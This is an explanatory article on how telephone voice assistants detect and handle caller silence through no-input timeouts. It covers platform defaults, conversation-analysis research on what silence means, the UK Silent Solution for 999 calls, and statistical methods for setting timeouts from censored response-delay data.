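# Caller silence and no-input timeouts in voice assistants

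## How a voice system registers that a caller has said nothing

A telephone voice assistant plays a prompt, which is anything it says to get an answer from the caller ("Please say your account number"), then listens and acts on the response. Companies have run such systems since the 1990s. The first were menus that took key presses and single words, and by 2026 they included agents built on speech models that can talk about almost anything. All of them need a rule for when the caller doesn't answer. Usually, if the software detects no speech or key press within a set time after the prompt, it records a no-input event. The system then has to wait longer, ask again, pass the call to a person or hang up.

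The log records the same entry whether a caller is confused or has gone to fetch a bank card. The entry also depends partly on settings that callers never see, so it is worth examining how the system produces these entries before drawing conclusions from them.

### One exchange on the clock

Much of the vocabulary comes from VoiceXML, a markup language for writing telephone dialogues. Version 2.0, published in 2004 by the web standards body W3C, defines a "noinput" event as one that occurs when the user has not responded within the timeout interval, or no-input timeout.

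Suppose a prompt asks for a six-digit account number on a platform with a no-input timeout of seven seconds, the default in *Recognition timeouts*, part of the speech recognition supplier Nuance's manuals. The timer starts when the prompt ends. Voice activity detection, software that labels each moment of incoming audio as speech or not speech, is already running. If the caller begins to speak 4.2 seconds later, the detector reports speech, the timer stops, and the system only has to work out when the caller has finished. If the caller is still looking for the letter with the number on it, the timer expires at 7.0 seconds and the platform records a no-input event, even if the caller starts reading out digits at 7.3 seconds.

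In the recogniser that Nuance's *Timers and timeouts* describes, the no-input timer starts by default when recognition starts, which may be before the prompt so that callers can interrupt. If the timer is set to three seconds and the prompt is longer than that, a caller who waits for the end of the question is still silent when the recogniser times out with the message "No-Input Timeout (audio silence)". The remedy is to delay the timer until playback finishes. The timer can also start too late. Google Cloud warns that silence left at the end of a recorded prompt counts as playback and can delay the timer, so the caller gets more time than the setting suggests.

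### End of speech, and speech the system cannot use

VoiceXML has two further silence timers, both end-of-speech timeouts, which run only after the caller has spoken. The first, "completetimeout", applies when the caller's words fully match the active grammar (the set of answers the system can accept at that point) and nothing more could follow. The W3C considers 0.3 to 1.0 seconds reasonable for this timeout. The second, "incompletetimeout", applies when the words so far are only the beginning of an acceptable answer, or are acceptable but could still go on. It is usually longer, since people pause to breathe.

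In the account-number example, a caller says "four seven one" and stops to find the next line. The caller has given only three of the six digits, so the incompletetimeout is running. Nuance sets this timeout to 1.5 seconds by default and recommends 0.5 seconds for yes-or-no questions and 2.5 for strings of digits. If the pause lasts longer than the timeout, the recogniser rejects the fragment. If the caller goes on to say all six digits, the completetimeout applies instead and the recogniser returns the number.

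A rejected fragment produces a "no match" event, meaning the system received speech but could not turn it into an accepted answer. The same event occurs when the recogniser's confidence in its result falls below a threshold, which VoiceXML sets at 0.5 by default. Unlike a no-input event, a no match indicates that there is at least some sound on the line that resembles a person. Under the W3C's rules, a no match also counts as a recognition and sets the variable that holds the last result, whereas a no-input event leaves that variable unchanged.

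Developers do not always preserve the distinction. Nuance warns that timeouts set too short cut callers off in mid-pause and generate no-match or no-input events, and that recovering from these lengthens the call more than a longer timeout would have. In one W3C code sample, evidently written as a joke, the program treats three silences at a password prompt the same as three wrong passwords. It plays "Security violation!" to the caller and submits the user's name to a page called "apprehend_felon".

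### Defaults from three seconds to ten

The W3C left the default no-input timeout to each platform, and the defaults vary. Plum Voice's *timeout* gives three seconds. For Amazon's Lex, a service for building conversational bots, an AWS answer to the forum question *what is the maximum value for "x-amz-lex:audio:start-timeout-ms:." ?* gives a default of four seconds and a maximum of ten. (The developer who asked had set eight seconds but seemed to get six in testing.) Google Cloud sets a default of five seconds for Dialogflow CX, its platform for phone and chat agents, but recommends eight with chirp_3, one of its newer speech recognisers. Parloa's *No User Input* gives ten seconds, after which the system prompts the caller again, which is called a reprompt. By default, it reprompts up to ten times before hanging up, so a silent call can last well over a minute and a half.

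Nuance's documentation pages give different defaults, probably because they describe different products or versions. For the no-input timeout, Nuance's *timeout* lists seven seconds, as in the example above, while *Prompt and collect properties* lists five. The end-of-speech defaults also vary. Nuance's *completetimeout* lists 0.25 seconds, but the page on recognition timeouts lists zero. Another Nuance page lists the incompletetimeout as 0.75 seconds, half the value used above. An operator who relies on a page for a different product or version will misjudge how long callers get.

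If a caller takes six seconds to answer, Plum, Lex and Dialogflow CX record a no-input event by default, while Parloa's default settings allow enough time for the answer to register. Whether a no-input event occurs therefore depends on both the caller's delay and the operator's threshold, and a rise in these events after a software change may mean only that somebody shortened the timer. The right timer length depends on how quickly people answer different kinds of question.

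Even a timeout written into the program may not take effect. In September 2006, a developer named Dan Evans told a W3C mailing list that he had set a one-second timeout for a question, but the no-input event came after seven seconds. Robert replied in *Timeout property or timeout attribute?*, recalling two or three platforms that would have waited one second and another that would have waited seven. He had come to think seven was correct because the timeout belongs to the prompt, and Evans had attached his to a question that had no prompt of its own.

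### False silences and hidden ones

The no-input timer measures how long the system has gone without detecting speech, and detection depends on a threshold. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes this threshold as a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers requiring louder audio. VoiceXML has a comparable sensitivity setting. If a caller speaks softly or holds the phone at arm's length, the system can log them as silent even though they talked through the entire timeout.

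A caller who speaks while accidentally muted can also trigger a no-input timeout, depending on what the caller's app does with its audio stream. Pydantic, which makes a software framework for AI agents, advises developers to keep sending frames of digital silence while the microphone is muted. If the frames stop, the provider's software may treat the caller's last stretch of speech as unfinished indefinitely and never register a silence. For Google's speech models, the *Live API capabilities guide* calls for an end-of-stream message whenever the audio pauses for more than a second. Speech lost on a bad connection can also lead to a timeout, because the timer keeps running if the speech doesn't reach the detector.

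The reverse error is to miss a real silence because of background sound. Current voice activity detectors respond to speech and largely ignore other sound; Pydantic notes that a pure tone may never trigger them. A humming refrigerator is therefore fairly harmless, but a television or a conversation at the next desk is a problem because both consist of speech. The detector stops the no-input timer, the recogniser tries to match the background speech to the list of acceptable answers, and the log shows a no match or, worse, an answer the caller never gave. Raising the detection threshold excludes some background voices but also more of the quiet callers.

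### Agents built on language models

Newer agents often have no grammar or fixed menu, but most still use a timer to handle a caller's silence. OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build agents that take in and produce speech directly, has had one since 2025. *Developer notes on the Realtime API* (Bakkum, 2025) explains that the idle timeout starts when the audio of the model's last reply finishes playing. The server calculates this point by adding the reply's playing time to the time when the model finished generating it. If voice activity detection finds no speech before the timeout ends, the model says something like "Are you still there?" Developers can leave the timeout off or set it to between 5 and 30 seconds.

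When the timer expires, the server adds the supposedly empty audio to the conversation so that the model can check whether the detector missed something. This improves on the older VoiceXML approach, which has no built-in way to recheck the audio after the platform throws a no-input event.

The built-in idle timer works only with OpenAI's silence-based detection. It is unavailable in the alternative mode, which estimates from the caller's words whether the utterance is complete and waits longer after a sentence that trails off. *Class InputAudioBufferTimeoutTriggered*, a reference page for programmers, describes a separate timeout event that marks where the silence began and ended. But a developer who connected by WebSocket, one of the available connection types, reported in the forum thread *WebSocket* that this event never arrived. According to the developer, an expired timer and a finished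 sentence both appeared as "speech stopped", so the application could not distinguish a reply to the caller's speech from a reply to silence.

LiveKit, a widely used framework for voice agents, changes the caller's state to "away" after both sides have been silent for a set period. The sample program in LiveKit's *How to implement call greeting retries in voice agents* sets this period to ten seconds. The first two times it runs out, the agent repeats its greeting and asks whether anyone is there. The third time, the agent says it has had no response and ends the call. Any sign of the caller resets the count.

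LiveKit's away timer measures time without detected speech, so it can run out while the caller is still talking. In the LiveKit forum post *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model giving 2 major issues*, Madhur_Zanwar described calls that ended this way while the caller was talking without a break. The speech detection built into Google's model did not send its results to LiveKit, so the timer kept running. Adding a second detector on LiveKit's side fixed the problem, and another user could not reproduce it with an earlier Gemini model. Google now classes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as a legacy preview and recommends Gemini 3.8 Live instead.

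Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic leaves more to the developer. AWS's *Handling input events with the bidirectional API* lists only one turn-detection setting for a session, which is high, medium or low sensitivity to the end of speech. Mastra, another maker of agent software, equates these levels with pauses of roughly 1.5, 1.75 and 2 seconds. None of them applies to a caller who never starts speaking, so an application needs its own timer to respond to that silence.

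### What the log holds, and what a system learns from it

Voice systems record little about a caller's silence. AudioCodes sells software that connects telephone lines to bots, and the message described in its *Receiving no user input notification* contains only an event name and the number of times the timeout has expired. sipgate's *User Input Timeout Event* adds a session identifier, the telephone numbers and the direction of the call. Combined with the system's own records, this usually gives a log with the time of the event, the dialogue state (the point the call had reached, such as "waiting for the account number") and a count. VoiceXML keeps a separate count for each question and resets it when the caller re-enters the form, so a count of 1 may not be the first silence of the call. None of these records includes the cause of the silence. Some suppliers build an assumption about the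 caller into their definitions. AWS, for example, describes the Lex bot as assuming, once its timer runs out, that the customer is not going to speak or press a key. This is a guess, because the timer has measured only elapsed time.

The system then follows its dialogue policy, the rule for choosing an action in each dialogue state. A developer can write this rule by hand, as in LiveKit's sample program, which greets the caller again after the first and second silences and hangs up after the third. A system can also learn its policy from past calls by trying different actions in the same state and favouring those that went well.

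To learn, a voice system needs a reward, which is a number that scores how well a single turn or a whole call went. Training adjusts the system to make this number as large as possible. Suppose a booking line scores each completed booking 1 and each abandoned call 0. If calls average 0.7 with an eight-second timeout and 0.6 with a five-second one, the system will learn to use eight seconds. Few operators can have people score every call, so developers may train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score from the record of the call. That record includes the no-input events with their times, states and counts, and the reward model has to infer from the rest of the record whether a given silence was a bad sign, a good sign or neither.

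## What a caller's silence can mean

A no-input event can have at least seven causes, not counting speech that the detector missed. The caller may not know what to say, or may be thinking, looking something up or busy with something else. Some callers are waiting because they believe the system has more to say. A few would rather not answer, and some have gone. A caller looking for a bank card wants time, while one who did not understand the question wants help, so the same reprompt can suit one and annoy the other.

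### Pause, gap and lapse

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, classify silences by where they fall. The usual scheme comes from a 1974 paper by Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. As Heldner and Edlund (2010) explain in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, a pause is a silence inside one speaker's turn, a gap is a short silence between turns, and a lapse is a longer one. A caller who stops after "four seven one" to find the next line is pausing, while the silence between "Please say your account number" and the first digit is a gap.

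An unanswered prompt fits this scheme of pauses, gaps and lapses badly, because the label depends on who speaks next. If the same speaker starts again, the silence counts as a pause, even if the other person could have spoken. So when a system asks a question, waits seven seconds and reprompts, the silence is a pause in the system's own speech. If the caller had spoken just before the reprompt, the same silence would have been a gap or a lapse. The system must act when the timer expires, before the next speaker is known. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reserves "silence" for a fourth case, a meaningful absence of speech such as the one after a question. That is closer to a no-input event, although it assumes the absence is meaningful.

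Most gaps in conversation are very short. In a ten-language comparison that Levinson and Torreira cite, the average response time to a yes-or-no question ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish, with English at 236. Telephone figures are similar. In sixteen calls between American friends, the average gap was between 345 and 456 milliseconds, depending on how the researchers set their speech detector. *Using Transition Duration to Improve Turn-taking in Conversational Agents* (Threlkeld, Umair and de Ruiter, 2022) reports that in 75 American telephone conversations, the average silence was 311 milliseconds before a change of speaker and 462 before the same speaker went on. These averages exclude overlapping speech, and also silences of more than a second because those may be signs of trouble.

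A seven-second timeout is more than twenty times that first average. By the time a no-input event occurs, something has probably delayed the answer, but the averages don't indicate what.

The question a caller was asked is often the best clue to what their silence means. Questions that begin with words like "what" or "where" take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions, according to Levinson and Torreira. In *Timing responses to questions in dialogue*, Strömbergsson, Hjalmarsson and colleagues (2013) found that the type of question, the type of answer and the topic all affected response times in Swedish and American conversations. Heldner and Edlund, surveying earlier work, report that gaps also tend to lengthen when a task is complex or unfamiliar. Two seconds of silence is therefore more unusual after "Is that correct?" than after "What is the problem with your router?"

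### Confusion and thinking

A caller may be silent because they don't understand what the system is asking or know which answers it will accept. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in the Australian language Garrwa, lists the reasons analysts have given for delayed answers between people. They include an unclear reference, a word the listener did not catch, and knowledge the speaker wrongly assumed the listener had. Telephone menus are prone to the last of these problems. For example, "Which plan are you calling about?" is hard to answer for a customer who has never heard the company's names for its plans.

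A "what?" or a half-started answer is good evidence that the caller is confused. So is a second silence after the system repeats the same words, or silence from many different callers at the same question. A confused caller would like simpler wording, examples of what to say, or a person to talk to.

A caller who is thinking seems much the same from outside. They have understood the question but are still choosing an answer or how to phrase it. Between people, the thinker usually signals this with an "um", a drawn-out syllable or "let me see", which also keeps the other person from jumping in. This caller wants more time, and help is unwelcome because a reprompt interrupts their thinking.

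The signs may be missing when people talk to a machine. *Root Causes of Lost Time and User Stress* (2005), by Ward, Rivera and two colleagues at the University of Texas at El Paso, compared how the same people talked to a voice system and to a human operator. The participants were 20 computer science students with little or no experience of such systems, and 11 of them were native speakers of English. Each student received a mock credit-card statement, a mock bank statement and three tasks: find out a balance, review recent transactions and make a payment. Every student went through a similar list once with the system and once with the operator, and the researchers balanced the order. To keep the calls comparable, the operator followed the system's prompts and sequence of questions and mostly used its vocabulary.

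A task took 130 seconds on average with the system and 40 with the operator. Of 60 possible tasks in each condition, the students completed 35 with the system and 46 with the operator. The researchers then labelled the recordings by hand to see where the extra time had gone. Longer system prompts accounted for 29% of it, error recovery for about 27% and the system's slow replies for about 20%. Another 16%, or roughly 14 seconds per task, was silence from the student, either before an answer or in place of one. The researchers had not expected this share to be so high.

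Ward and Rivera thought the students spent much of this silence working out what to say and how to say it, presumably because they expected the system to handle specific, concise speech better. The students also used few fillers, probably because the system misrecognised them or because the students feared that it would. A caller who would say "um, hang on, it's the second one" to a person may therefore think in silence for several seconds when talking to a machine. Some of the silence probably came from confusion, since the system's prompts did not always fit the point the conversation had reached.

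The explanation is based on the researchers' interpretation of the recordings, and they did not divide the 16% between thinking and confusion. They built their system in about 200 hours and did not tune its prompts or timeouts, so the share may be smaller on a polished service. But every student talked to both, so the result can't be due to a group of unusually quiet people.

### Looking something up or talking to someone else

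Few people know their account number by heart, so a caller who is asked for it without warning usually has to find a letter, a card or an email. The strongest evidence that a silent caller is searching is that the system has just asked for the number. Rustling paper, a drawer opening, typing or muttered digits would support that reading. Ward and Rivera's students had their statements in front of them, so searching can explain little of their silence, though it may explain a good deal on a real billing line. A caller who is searching wants the system to wait, keep its place and be listening when the first digit comes.

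A caller may fall silent because of an interruption, which can come at any point in the call. The doorbell rings, a child needs something or a colleague leans over the desk. The clues are a second voice, the caller's own voice sounding further away, or words that don't fit the question. When the caller returns, they may want a short reminder of where the call had got to, though someone who was searching for a number hardly needs one.

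People may suppress side talk around a machine, though it should be the easiest of these clues to hear. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analyses video of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper in 2022, and of people at home in 2025 using ChatGPT's voice mode while they played cards or read the newspaper. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger a reply. A caller who expects this could well cover the phone or say nothing, where they would have told a human agent "sorry, one second". The recordings come from a few settings and do not show how often callers do this on service lines.

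### Each side waiting for the other

Sometimes the caller is silent because the system is. Levow (1997), in *Making Sense of Silence in Speech User Interfaces*, described the problem from the caller's end of the line. On the telephone, a caller can judge what a system is doing only by what comes out of the earpiece, and a silent system could be in any of seven states:

- it has detected the start of the caller's speech and is waiting for the end;
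- it is still recognising the words;
- it is working out what they mean;
- it is carrying out the request;
- it is between two parts of a longer message;
- it has finished and is waiting for the caller;
- it has crashed.

A caller may stay silent because they think the system has only paused, when it has finished its message. The caller waits for the next item in a list while the no-input timer runs. Levow reported that callers in this position became frustrated and confused, and sometimes tried a tentative answer, asked "hello?" or pressed keys to prompt the system. These attempts often led to misrecognitions, which made the problem worse.

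A "hello?" or a stray key press is a fairly specific sign that the caller doesn't know whether it is their turn to speak. A preceding prompt that is a long list, or a statement with no question at the end, leaves the caller unsure whether the system has finished. Levow thought such difficulties were most evident when control of the conversation shifts, for instance when the caller regains the initiative after the system has asked a series of clarifying questions. A short reprompt is enough to tell the caller that it is their turn.

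When a system plays a tone before listening, the caller and the system can also end up waiting for each other. Levow noted that even experienced users answer too early, after the prompt but before the tone, and that the recogniser then often makes an error. If it misses the answer altogether, the caller waits for a response, and the log records no input even though the caller spoke.

Callers may also learn to sit through silence from the system's own delays. Levow cites a finding that people on the telephone leave more than a second between turns only about 5% of the time, and that when they do, one of them acts to restart the conversation. A very experienced user of one speech system of the period could expect to wait 2.6 seconds on average for a reply, and sometimes more than six. Recognition is much faster now, but a system can still go quiet while it fetches a booking, and the caller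 can't hear the difference between that and a system waiting for an answer. Levow's paper, a short contribution to a design workshop, has no data on how often caller and system end up waiting for each other.

### Declining to answer

In conversation between people, a slow answer often suggests an unfavorable one. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds and then answers his own question: "Probably not."

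The usual explanation is that turning down an invitation may offend, whereas accepting one doesn't, so people tend to lead up to a refusal with a breath, a "well", some thanks or an excuse. These delay the refusal, and listeners learn to take a delay as a sign that one may be coming. In a 2006 experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan, people listened to simulated telephone calls in which one speaker agreed to a request ("Sure!") after a silence of between zero and 1.2 seconds. The longer the silence, the less willing the speaker seemed. *The significance of silence* reports a similar effect in brain recordings. When the reply came after 300 milliseconds, a "no" produced a response typical of unexpected words, compared with a "yes". When it came after a full second, the difference disappeared.

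The warning is less reliable than these results suggest. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) timed 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations and similar actions in recorded telephone calls. Most refusals were not late. Measured to the first word, the most common delay was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. The two differed only among the slow answers, where 25% of refusals began after roughly 700 milliseconds, compared with 8.9% of acceptances. Because the sample contained more acceptances, these percentages amount to about 18 late refusals and 11 late acceptances, so a late answer was a refusal roughly six times in ten. The opening word was a better guide. Answers that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 21% for answers with no such opening and no audible breath.

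The inference may not carry over to a machine, for several reasons. Kendrick and Torreira studied requests and invitations, which a person can turn down. "What is your account number?" is a request for information, and a caller who wants the call to succeed has little reason to refuse. Callers also have less reason to delay a refusal. Conversation analysts call a refusal "dispreferred" because it goes against what the other person's words invite, and *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response* also counts not answering a question as dispreferred. People soften such responses to spare each other's feelings, but a caller who does not want to hear about a new savings account can say "no" to a machine at once, or hang up.

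Ward and Rivera's results also suggest this, because their students went quiet with a system during tasks they had agreed to do, and planning explains that better than reluctance does. Rudaz and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, describe people who learned to speak only in the short periods when a robot or voice assistant was listening, so some delays are just people waiting for the machine to listen. The timescales also differ widely, since even a three-second timer expires long after the 700-millisecond threshold. And long silences can end in a "yes". *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* describes a Toronto council meeting in 2013 at which a member asked Mayor Rob Ford whether he had bought illegal drugs in the last two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds, long enough for a voice system with a seven-second timeout to repeat the question,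 and then said "Yes I have."

The inference that a slow answer signals a refusal might still hold for offers, such as "Would you like to take a short survey?" A direct test would check whether people who are slow to answer a machine's offer then decline it. Neither Ward and Rivera nor Rudaz and colleagues set out to measure that.

Some callers decline to answer by saying nothing, most plausibly when the question is intrusive. A caller who has answered four questions promptly and stops at "Please say your date of birth" may be unwilling to give it, or may not want to say it aloud in a crowded shop. A sigh or an earlier "why do you need that?" would make unwillingness more likely. Such a caller wants a reason for the question, a way to skip it or another way to answer, such as the keypad.

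### Nobody on the line

When a caller hangs up, the telephone network normally signals this to the platform, and VoiceXML has a separate event for it. If the signal is late or never arrives, a no-input event occurs. This can happen when a mobile caller drives into a tunnel and the connection has not yet closed. A no-input event also occurs when a phone in someone's pocket places the call by accident.

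The condition of the line is better evidence than the conversation of whether the caller is still there. If audio packets stop arriving, or the audio goes completely silent without even faint room noise, the connection has probably failed, although a muted phone can look the same. Breathing makes it much more likely that the caller is present, while the sound of a television shows only that the line is open. Each unanswered reprompt makes it less likely that anyone is listening. If the connection dropped by accident, the caller would want the system to save what they had already entered, and perhaps to call back.

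### "Hold on", then forty seconds

Suppose a bank's assistant asks for an account number, and the caller says "hold on" and then nothing for 40 seconds. An older system that accepts only digits would treat "hold on" as a no match. Its log would show a failed recognition followed by a series of no-input events, much like the log of a caller having difficulty, and would omit the phrase that explains the silence.

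A newer agent may interpret the phrase correctly but still hang up too soon. LiveKit's sample program ends the call at the third ten-second silence. Under that rule, with a three-second greeting after each of the first two silences, this call would end after about 36 seconds, just before the caller came back with the number.

A caller who says "hold on" is probably not confused, refusing to answer or on a dead line, at least at that moment, but could be either searching for something or dealing with an interruption. The request for an account number suggests a search, but the system does not have to decide, because either way the caller has asked it to wait. The label conversation analysts would give the silence depends on how the system responds. If the system stays quiet until the caller returns, the 40 seconds are a pause in the caller's turn, but if it reprompts halfway through, the silence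 up to that point is a lapse.

A silence gets harder to interpret as it goes on. After half a minute, the connection may have dropped, or the caller may have put the phone down and forgotten it. The caller may also be back with the number and waiting for the system to speak, which is Levow's stalemate again. Because the cause can change during a silence, a single label for the whole silence will sometimes be wrong, however carefully someone chooses it. The sound of someone picking up the phone would be more useful to the system than the length of the silence.

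### Silent emergency calls

None of the seven causes covers a caller who urgently wants help but cannot speak, for example because of a speech impairment or an intruder in the next room. The UK has a set procedure for the second situation, and it shows how hard silence is to interpret, even for trained listeners.

Calls to 999 go first to a BT operator, who asks which service the caller needs. If a mobile caller doesn't speak, the operator may ask them to cough or tap the keys. If the operator still can't tell whether the call is genuine, it goes to a police system called the Silent Solution, which plays a recorded message of about 20 seconds asking the caller to press 55. Pressing 55 puts the call through to the police. A caller who neither speaks nor presses 55 will be cut off, according to *Make Yourself Heard*, an advice page from the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which oversees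 police complaints in England and Wales.

If a 999 operator gets no answer on a landline and hears only background noise, the operator transfers the call to the police, according to the Metropolitan Police's *How to make a silent 999 call*, which was current in November 2026. The rule is different for mobiles because it is easy to dial 999 by accident on a mobile, while people rarely do so on a landline. In June 2023, Devon and Cornwall Police's *Silent 999 calls* reported 169 silent calls between midnight and 7 p.m. on a single Sunday. The force thought an Android update had contributed, because it let people call 999 by pressing the power button five times. Mobiles made 77.3% of the 37.7 million emergency calls in 2024, according to the government's guidance page *999 and 112*.

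According to the IOPC's *National campaign to raise awareness of the Silent Solution system* (2019), operators received about 20,000 silent calls a day and sent about 5,000 of them to the Silent Solution, where about 50 callers pressed 55. The other 99% of calls sent there were probably mostly accidents or hoaxes, but a person in danger may not know to press 55.

Kerry Power did not know that a silent caller had to press 55 to reach the police. In December 2013 her former partner, who had been stalking her, broke into her home at night. She dialled 999 and kept silent so that he would not hear her. Her family say a police officer had told her that she could call without speaking and the police would come, though the IOPC could not establish the officer's exact words. When she did not respond to the operator, the call was transferred to the Silent Solution, an automated system, and it ended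 when nobody pressed 55. Devon and Cornwall Police never learned of the call, and her former partner killed her. Power had meant her silence as a request for help, but the automated system could not distinguish it from an accidental call by a phone in a pocket.

Other evidence can identify a genuine call when the caller gives no signal. The NPCC's *Police should review and improve the informative given about silent solutions*, from the body that represents UK police chiefs, reports that in October 2016 operators passed on about 60,000 calls in which nobody had asked for the police but background noise or other circumstances seemed suspicious. That is nearly 2,000 a day, around 40 times the daily number of callers who pressed 55 in the IOPC's later figures. The ratio is rough because the two counts come from different years and bodies. More recent numbers are scarce, and Police Scotland's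 *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) states that the force does not collect statistics on silent calls.

Pressing 55 connects a caller to a call handler but does not guarantee that officers will be sent. Full Fact's *The police won't always be dispatched if you dial 55* explains that the police base that decision partly on other information, such as previous calls. A number's history can matter more than anything the handler hears. In a case that led to the IOPC's *Recommendation* (2023), Hampshire police received several silent or abandoned calls from a number flagged for high-risk domestic violence. The force did not at first treat them as top priority, and hours later the caller was found with serious injuries from an assault. The IOPC found that Hampshire's call handlers had no clear guidance on silent calls at the time, and that national guidance on grading them was also lacking.

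## How long to wait before treating silence as no answer

Some silent callers want time and others want help. A short no-input timeout interrupts the first group and a long one keeps the second waiting, so any single setting is a compromise. Nuance recommends a longer timeout for prompts that make callers stop and think. It also warns that when callers are unsure how to respond, a timeout that is too short or too long can affect whether the transaction succeeds.

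### One setting, wrong in both directions

The billing system that Ward and Rivera tested on students reprompted after a fixed length of silence. This was sometimes too short, so the system spoke while students were still working out what it expected or what they wanted to do next, and sometimes too long, so students who wanted the follow-up help had to wait.

The timeout was both too long and too short for some students, who began talking at the same time as the system. They seemed willing either to take guidance or to work out the answer themselves. A shorter timeout would have given them help sooner, and a longer one would have let them finish thinking.

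The timeouts in the study were untuned, so it is weak evidence against a well-chosen fixed value. But the timeouts were sometimes too short and sometimes too long, so raising or lowering the value would have reduced one kind of failure and increased the other. Ward and Rivera ranked timeouts second only to recognition errors among the problems they saw. In the literature they surveyed, they found just two paragraphs of concrete guidance on how long a timeout should be.

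Measurements of the end-of-speech timeout suggest how steep the trade-off between interrupting speakers and making them wait can be. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulates an agent that listens to recorded Turkish speech and replies after a fixed silence. The median pause inside a speaker's turn was 0.50 seconds, but to interrupt no more than 10% of these pauses, the agent had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn, even when the speaker had plainly finished. Commercial systems often wait less. According to *People Making Conversation* (2026), OpenAI's speech detection has a default silence setting of 0.5 seconds, which would interrupt about half of the Turkish pauses.

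The no-input timeout involves the same trade-off over a longer period, because a caller who has not started speaking may still need to understand the question and find the answer.

### Setting the timeout from callers' own delays

An operator can choose the timeout by measuring how long callers take to answer each question. Witt-ehsani (2014), in *Method and apparatus of estimating optimum dialog state timeout settings*, describes such a method in a patent granted to the American company West Corporation. The inventor, Silke Witt-Ehsani, also publishes as Silke Witt. The method treats each dialogue state separately and has five steps:

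1. Collect the delays between the prompt and the caller's answer, from log files or while calls are in progress.
2. Fit a curve to the delays. The patent's example is a bell curve, G(x) = α·exp(−½((x − μ)/σ)²), where x is the delay in seconds, μ is the delay at the peak, σ is the spread and α is the height. A standard curve-fitting routine finds the values that bring the curve closest to the data.
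3. Add up the area under the curve from the left. This gives F(x), the share of answers that have arrived by x seconds.
4. Choose a target share, such as 95% or 98%.
5. Set the timeout to the value of x at which F(x) reaches the target.

The fifth step can be done without a graph. A later version of the patent, also held by West Corporation, suggests calculating F at a high value of x, such as 8 seconds, and then lowering x until F falls to 0.98.

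The results differ widely between questions. For an open-ended question, the mean delay was 3.6 seconds, and 98% of callers had responded by 7 seconds. For a menu that played when callers asked for an agent straight away, 98% had responded by 3 seconds. If an operator used 7 seconds for both, callers stuck at the menu would wait 4 seconds longer than the method recommends. A 3-second timeout for both, which is Plum Voice's default, would cut off more than half of the people who were about to answer the open question, assuming the delays fit a bell curve.

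The patent gives inconsistent figures for the open question. It describes a graph as showing 98.2% of responses within 3.65 seconds, which can't be right if the mean is 3.6, because only about half of a bell curve lies below its mean. The 3.65 is probably the mislabelled centre of the curve. The 7-second figure is compatible with the mean, and together they imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds, with 95% of responses arriving within a little over 6 seconds.

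The patent also describes its 98% figure sometimes as a share of callers and sometimes as a share of responses. These differ whenever some callers never answer. If one caller in ten never answers, 98% of responses come from about 88% of callers. The figure must refer to responses, since one of the patent's stated aims is to avoid waiting for people who are unlikely to respond at all.

Witt (2012), in *Caller response timing patterns in spoken dialog systems*, analysed data from live commercial systems and found that delays after the end of a prompt form a single peak, which supports fitting one smooth curve per dialogue state. The paper models the delays with a rational function (one polynomial divided by another), whereas the patent's worked example uses a bell curve. The choice matters for a 98% rule because two curves can be very similar around the peak, where most of the data lie, and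 still place the 98% point seconds apart.

### Answers that come too late to be counted

The main objection to the method is that it uses only answers that arrive before the timeout. If the timeout is 7 seconds, the log contains no delay longer than that. A caller who would have answered after 12 seconds is logged as a no-input event, which the curve-fitting step excludes.

Suppose 1,000 callers hear "Please read out the reference number on your bill", and the timeout is 7 seconds. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the system waited long enough, 900 would answer, but most have to find the bill first, and only 40% of the 900 can answer within 7 seconds. The log then contains 360 answers and 640 no-input events. Because every recorded answer came within 7 seconds, an operator who checks how long it took for 98% of them to arrive will also get a figure under 7 seconds. The operator concludes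 that the timeout is long enough, although it cut off 540 people who were going to answer.

If the operator then shortens the timeout to the new 98% point, the next log will miss a few more of the slower answers, and the recommended value will fall again. A fitted curve can reduce this effect because it may extend past the cut-off and restore part of the missing tail. How much it restores depends on the assumed shape. A bell curve falls away quickly on both sides, so it fits poorly when some callers answer from memory and others have to go and look up the answer.

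Witt-Ehsani's figures may have the same problem, because the patent does not give the timeout in force when callers answered the open question. If it was 7 seconds, the default in some of Nuance's products, an operator could learn very little from the finding that 98% of answers came within 7 seconds. The 3-second result for the menu is more reliable if the system listened for much longer than 3 seconds, because the log would then have included slower answers.

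Statisticians call a record such as "still silent after 7 seconds" a censored observation, because measurement stopped at 7 seconds and the full waiting time is known only to be longer. Medical researchers often have this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They do not know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, keeps these records and uses the partial information in them.

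Ordinary survival analysis assumes that the event eventually happens to everyone, but some callers will never answer. The model therefore includes a share p of callers who would answer the prompt if given unlimited time and a share 1 − p who would not. F(t) is then the fraction of the first group who have answered by t seconds. Medical statisticians call this a cure model because they use it for diseases from which some patients recover permanently.

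Each call then contributes to the estimate in one of two ways. A caller who answers after t seconds contributes p·f(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F is rising at t. A caller who is still silent at the timeout T contributes 1 − p·F(T), the probability of having heard nothing by then. This is the sum of 1 − p, the probability that the caller will never answer, and p(1 − F(T)), the probability that the caller would answer later. The software multiplies the contributions from all the calls and looks for the p and the shape of F that maximize the product. In the example, the 640 no-input events now count as evidence that many delays may be longer than 7 seconds.

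The log from a single timeout setting is often not enough to tell how many silent callers were about to answer. The 360 answers out of 1,000 fit p = 0.9 with F(7) = 0.40 and p = 0.4 with F(7) = 0.90 equally well, since both products are 0.36. In the first case, 540 of the silent callers were about to answer, and in the second only 40 were. The recorded delays help somewhat, because answers still arriving at a steady rate at 6.9 seconds suggest that more were coming. Beyond that, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of F.

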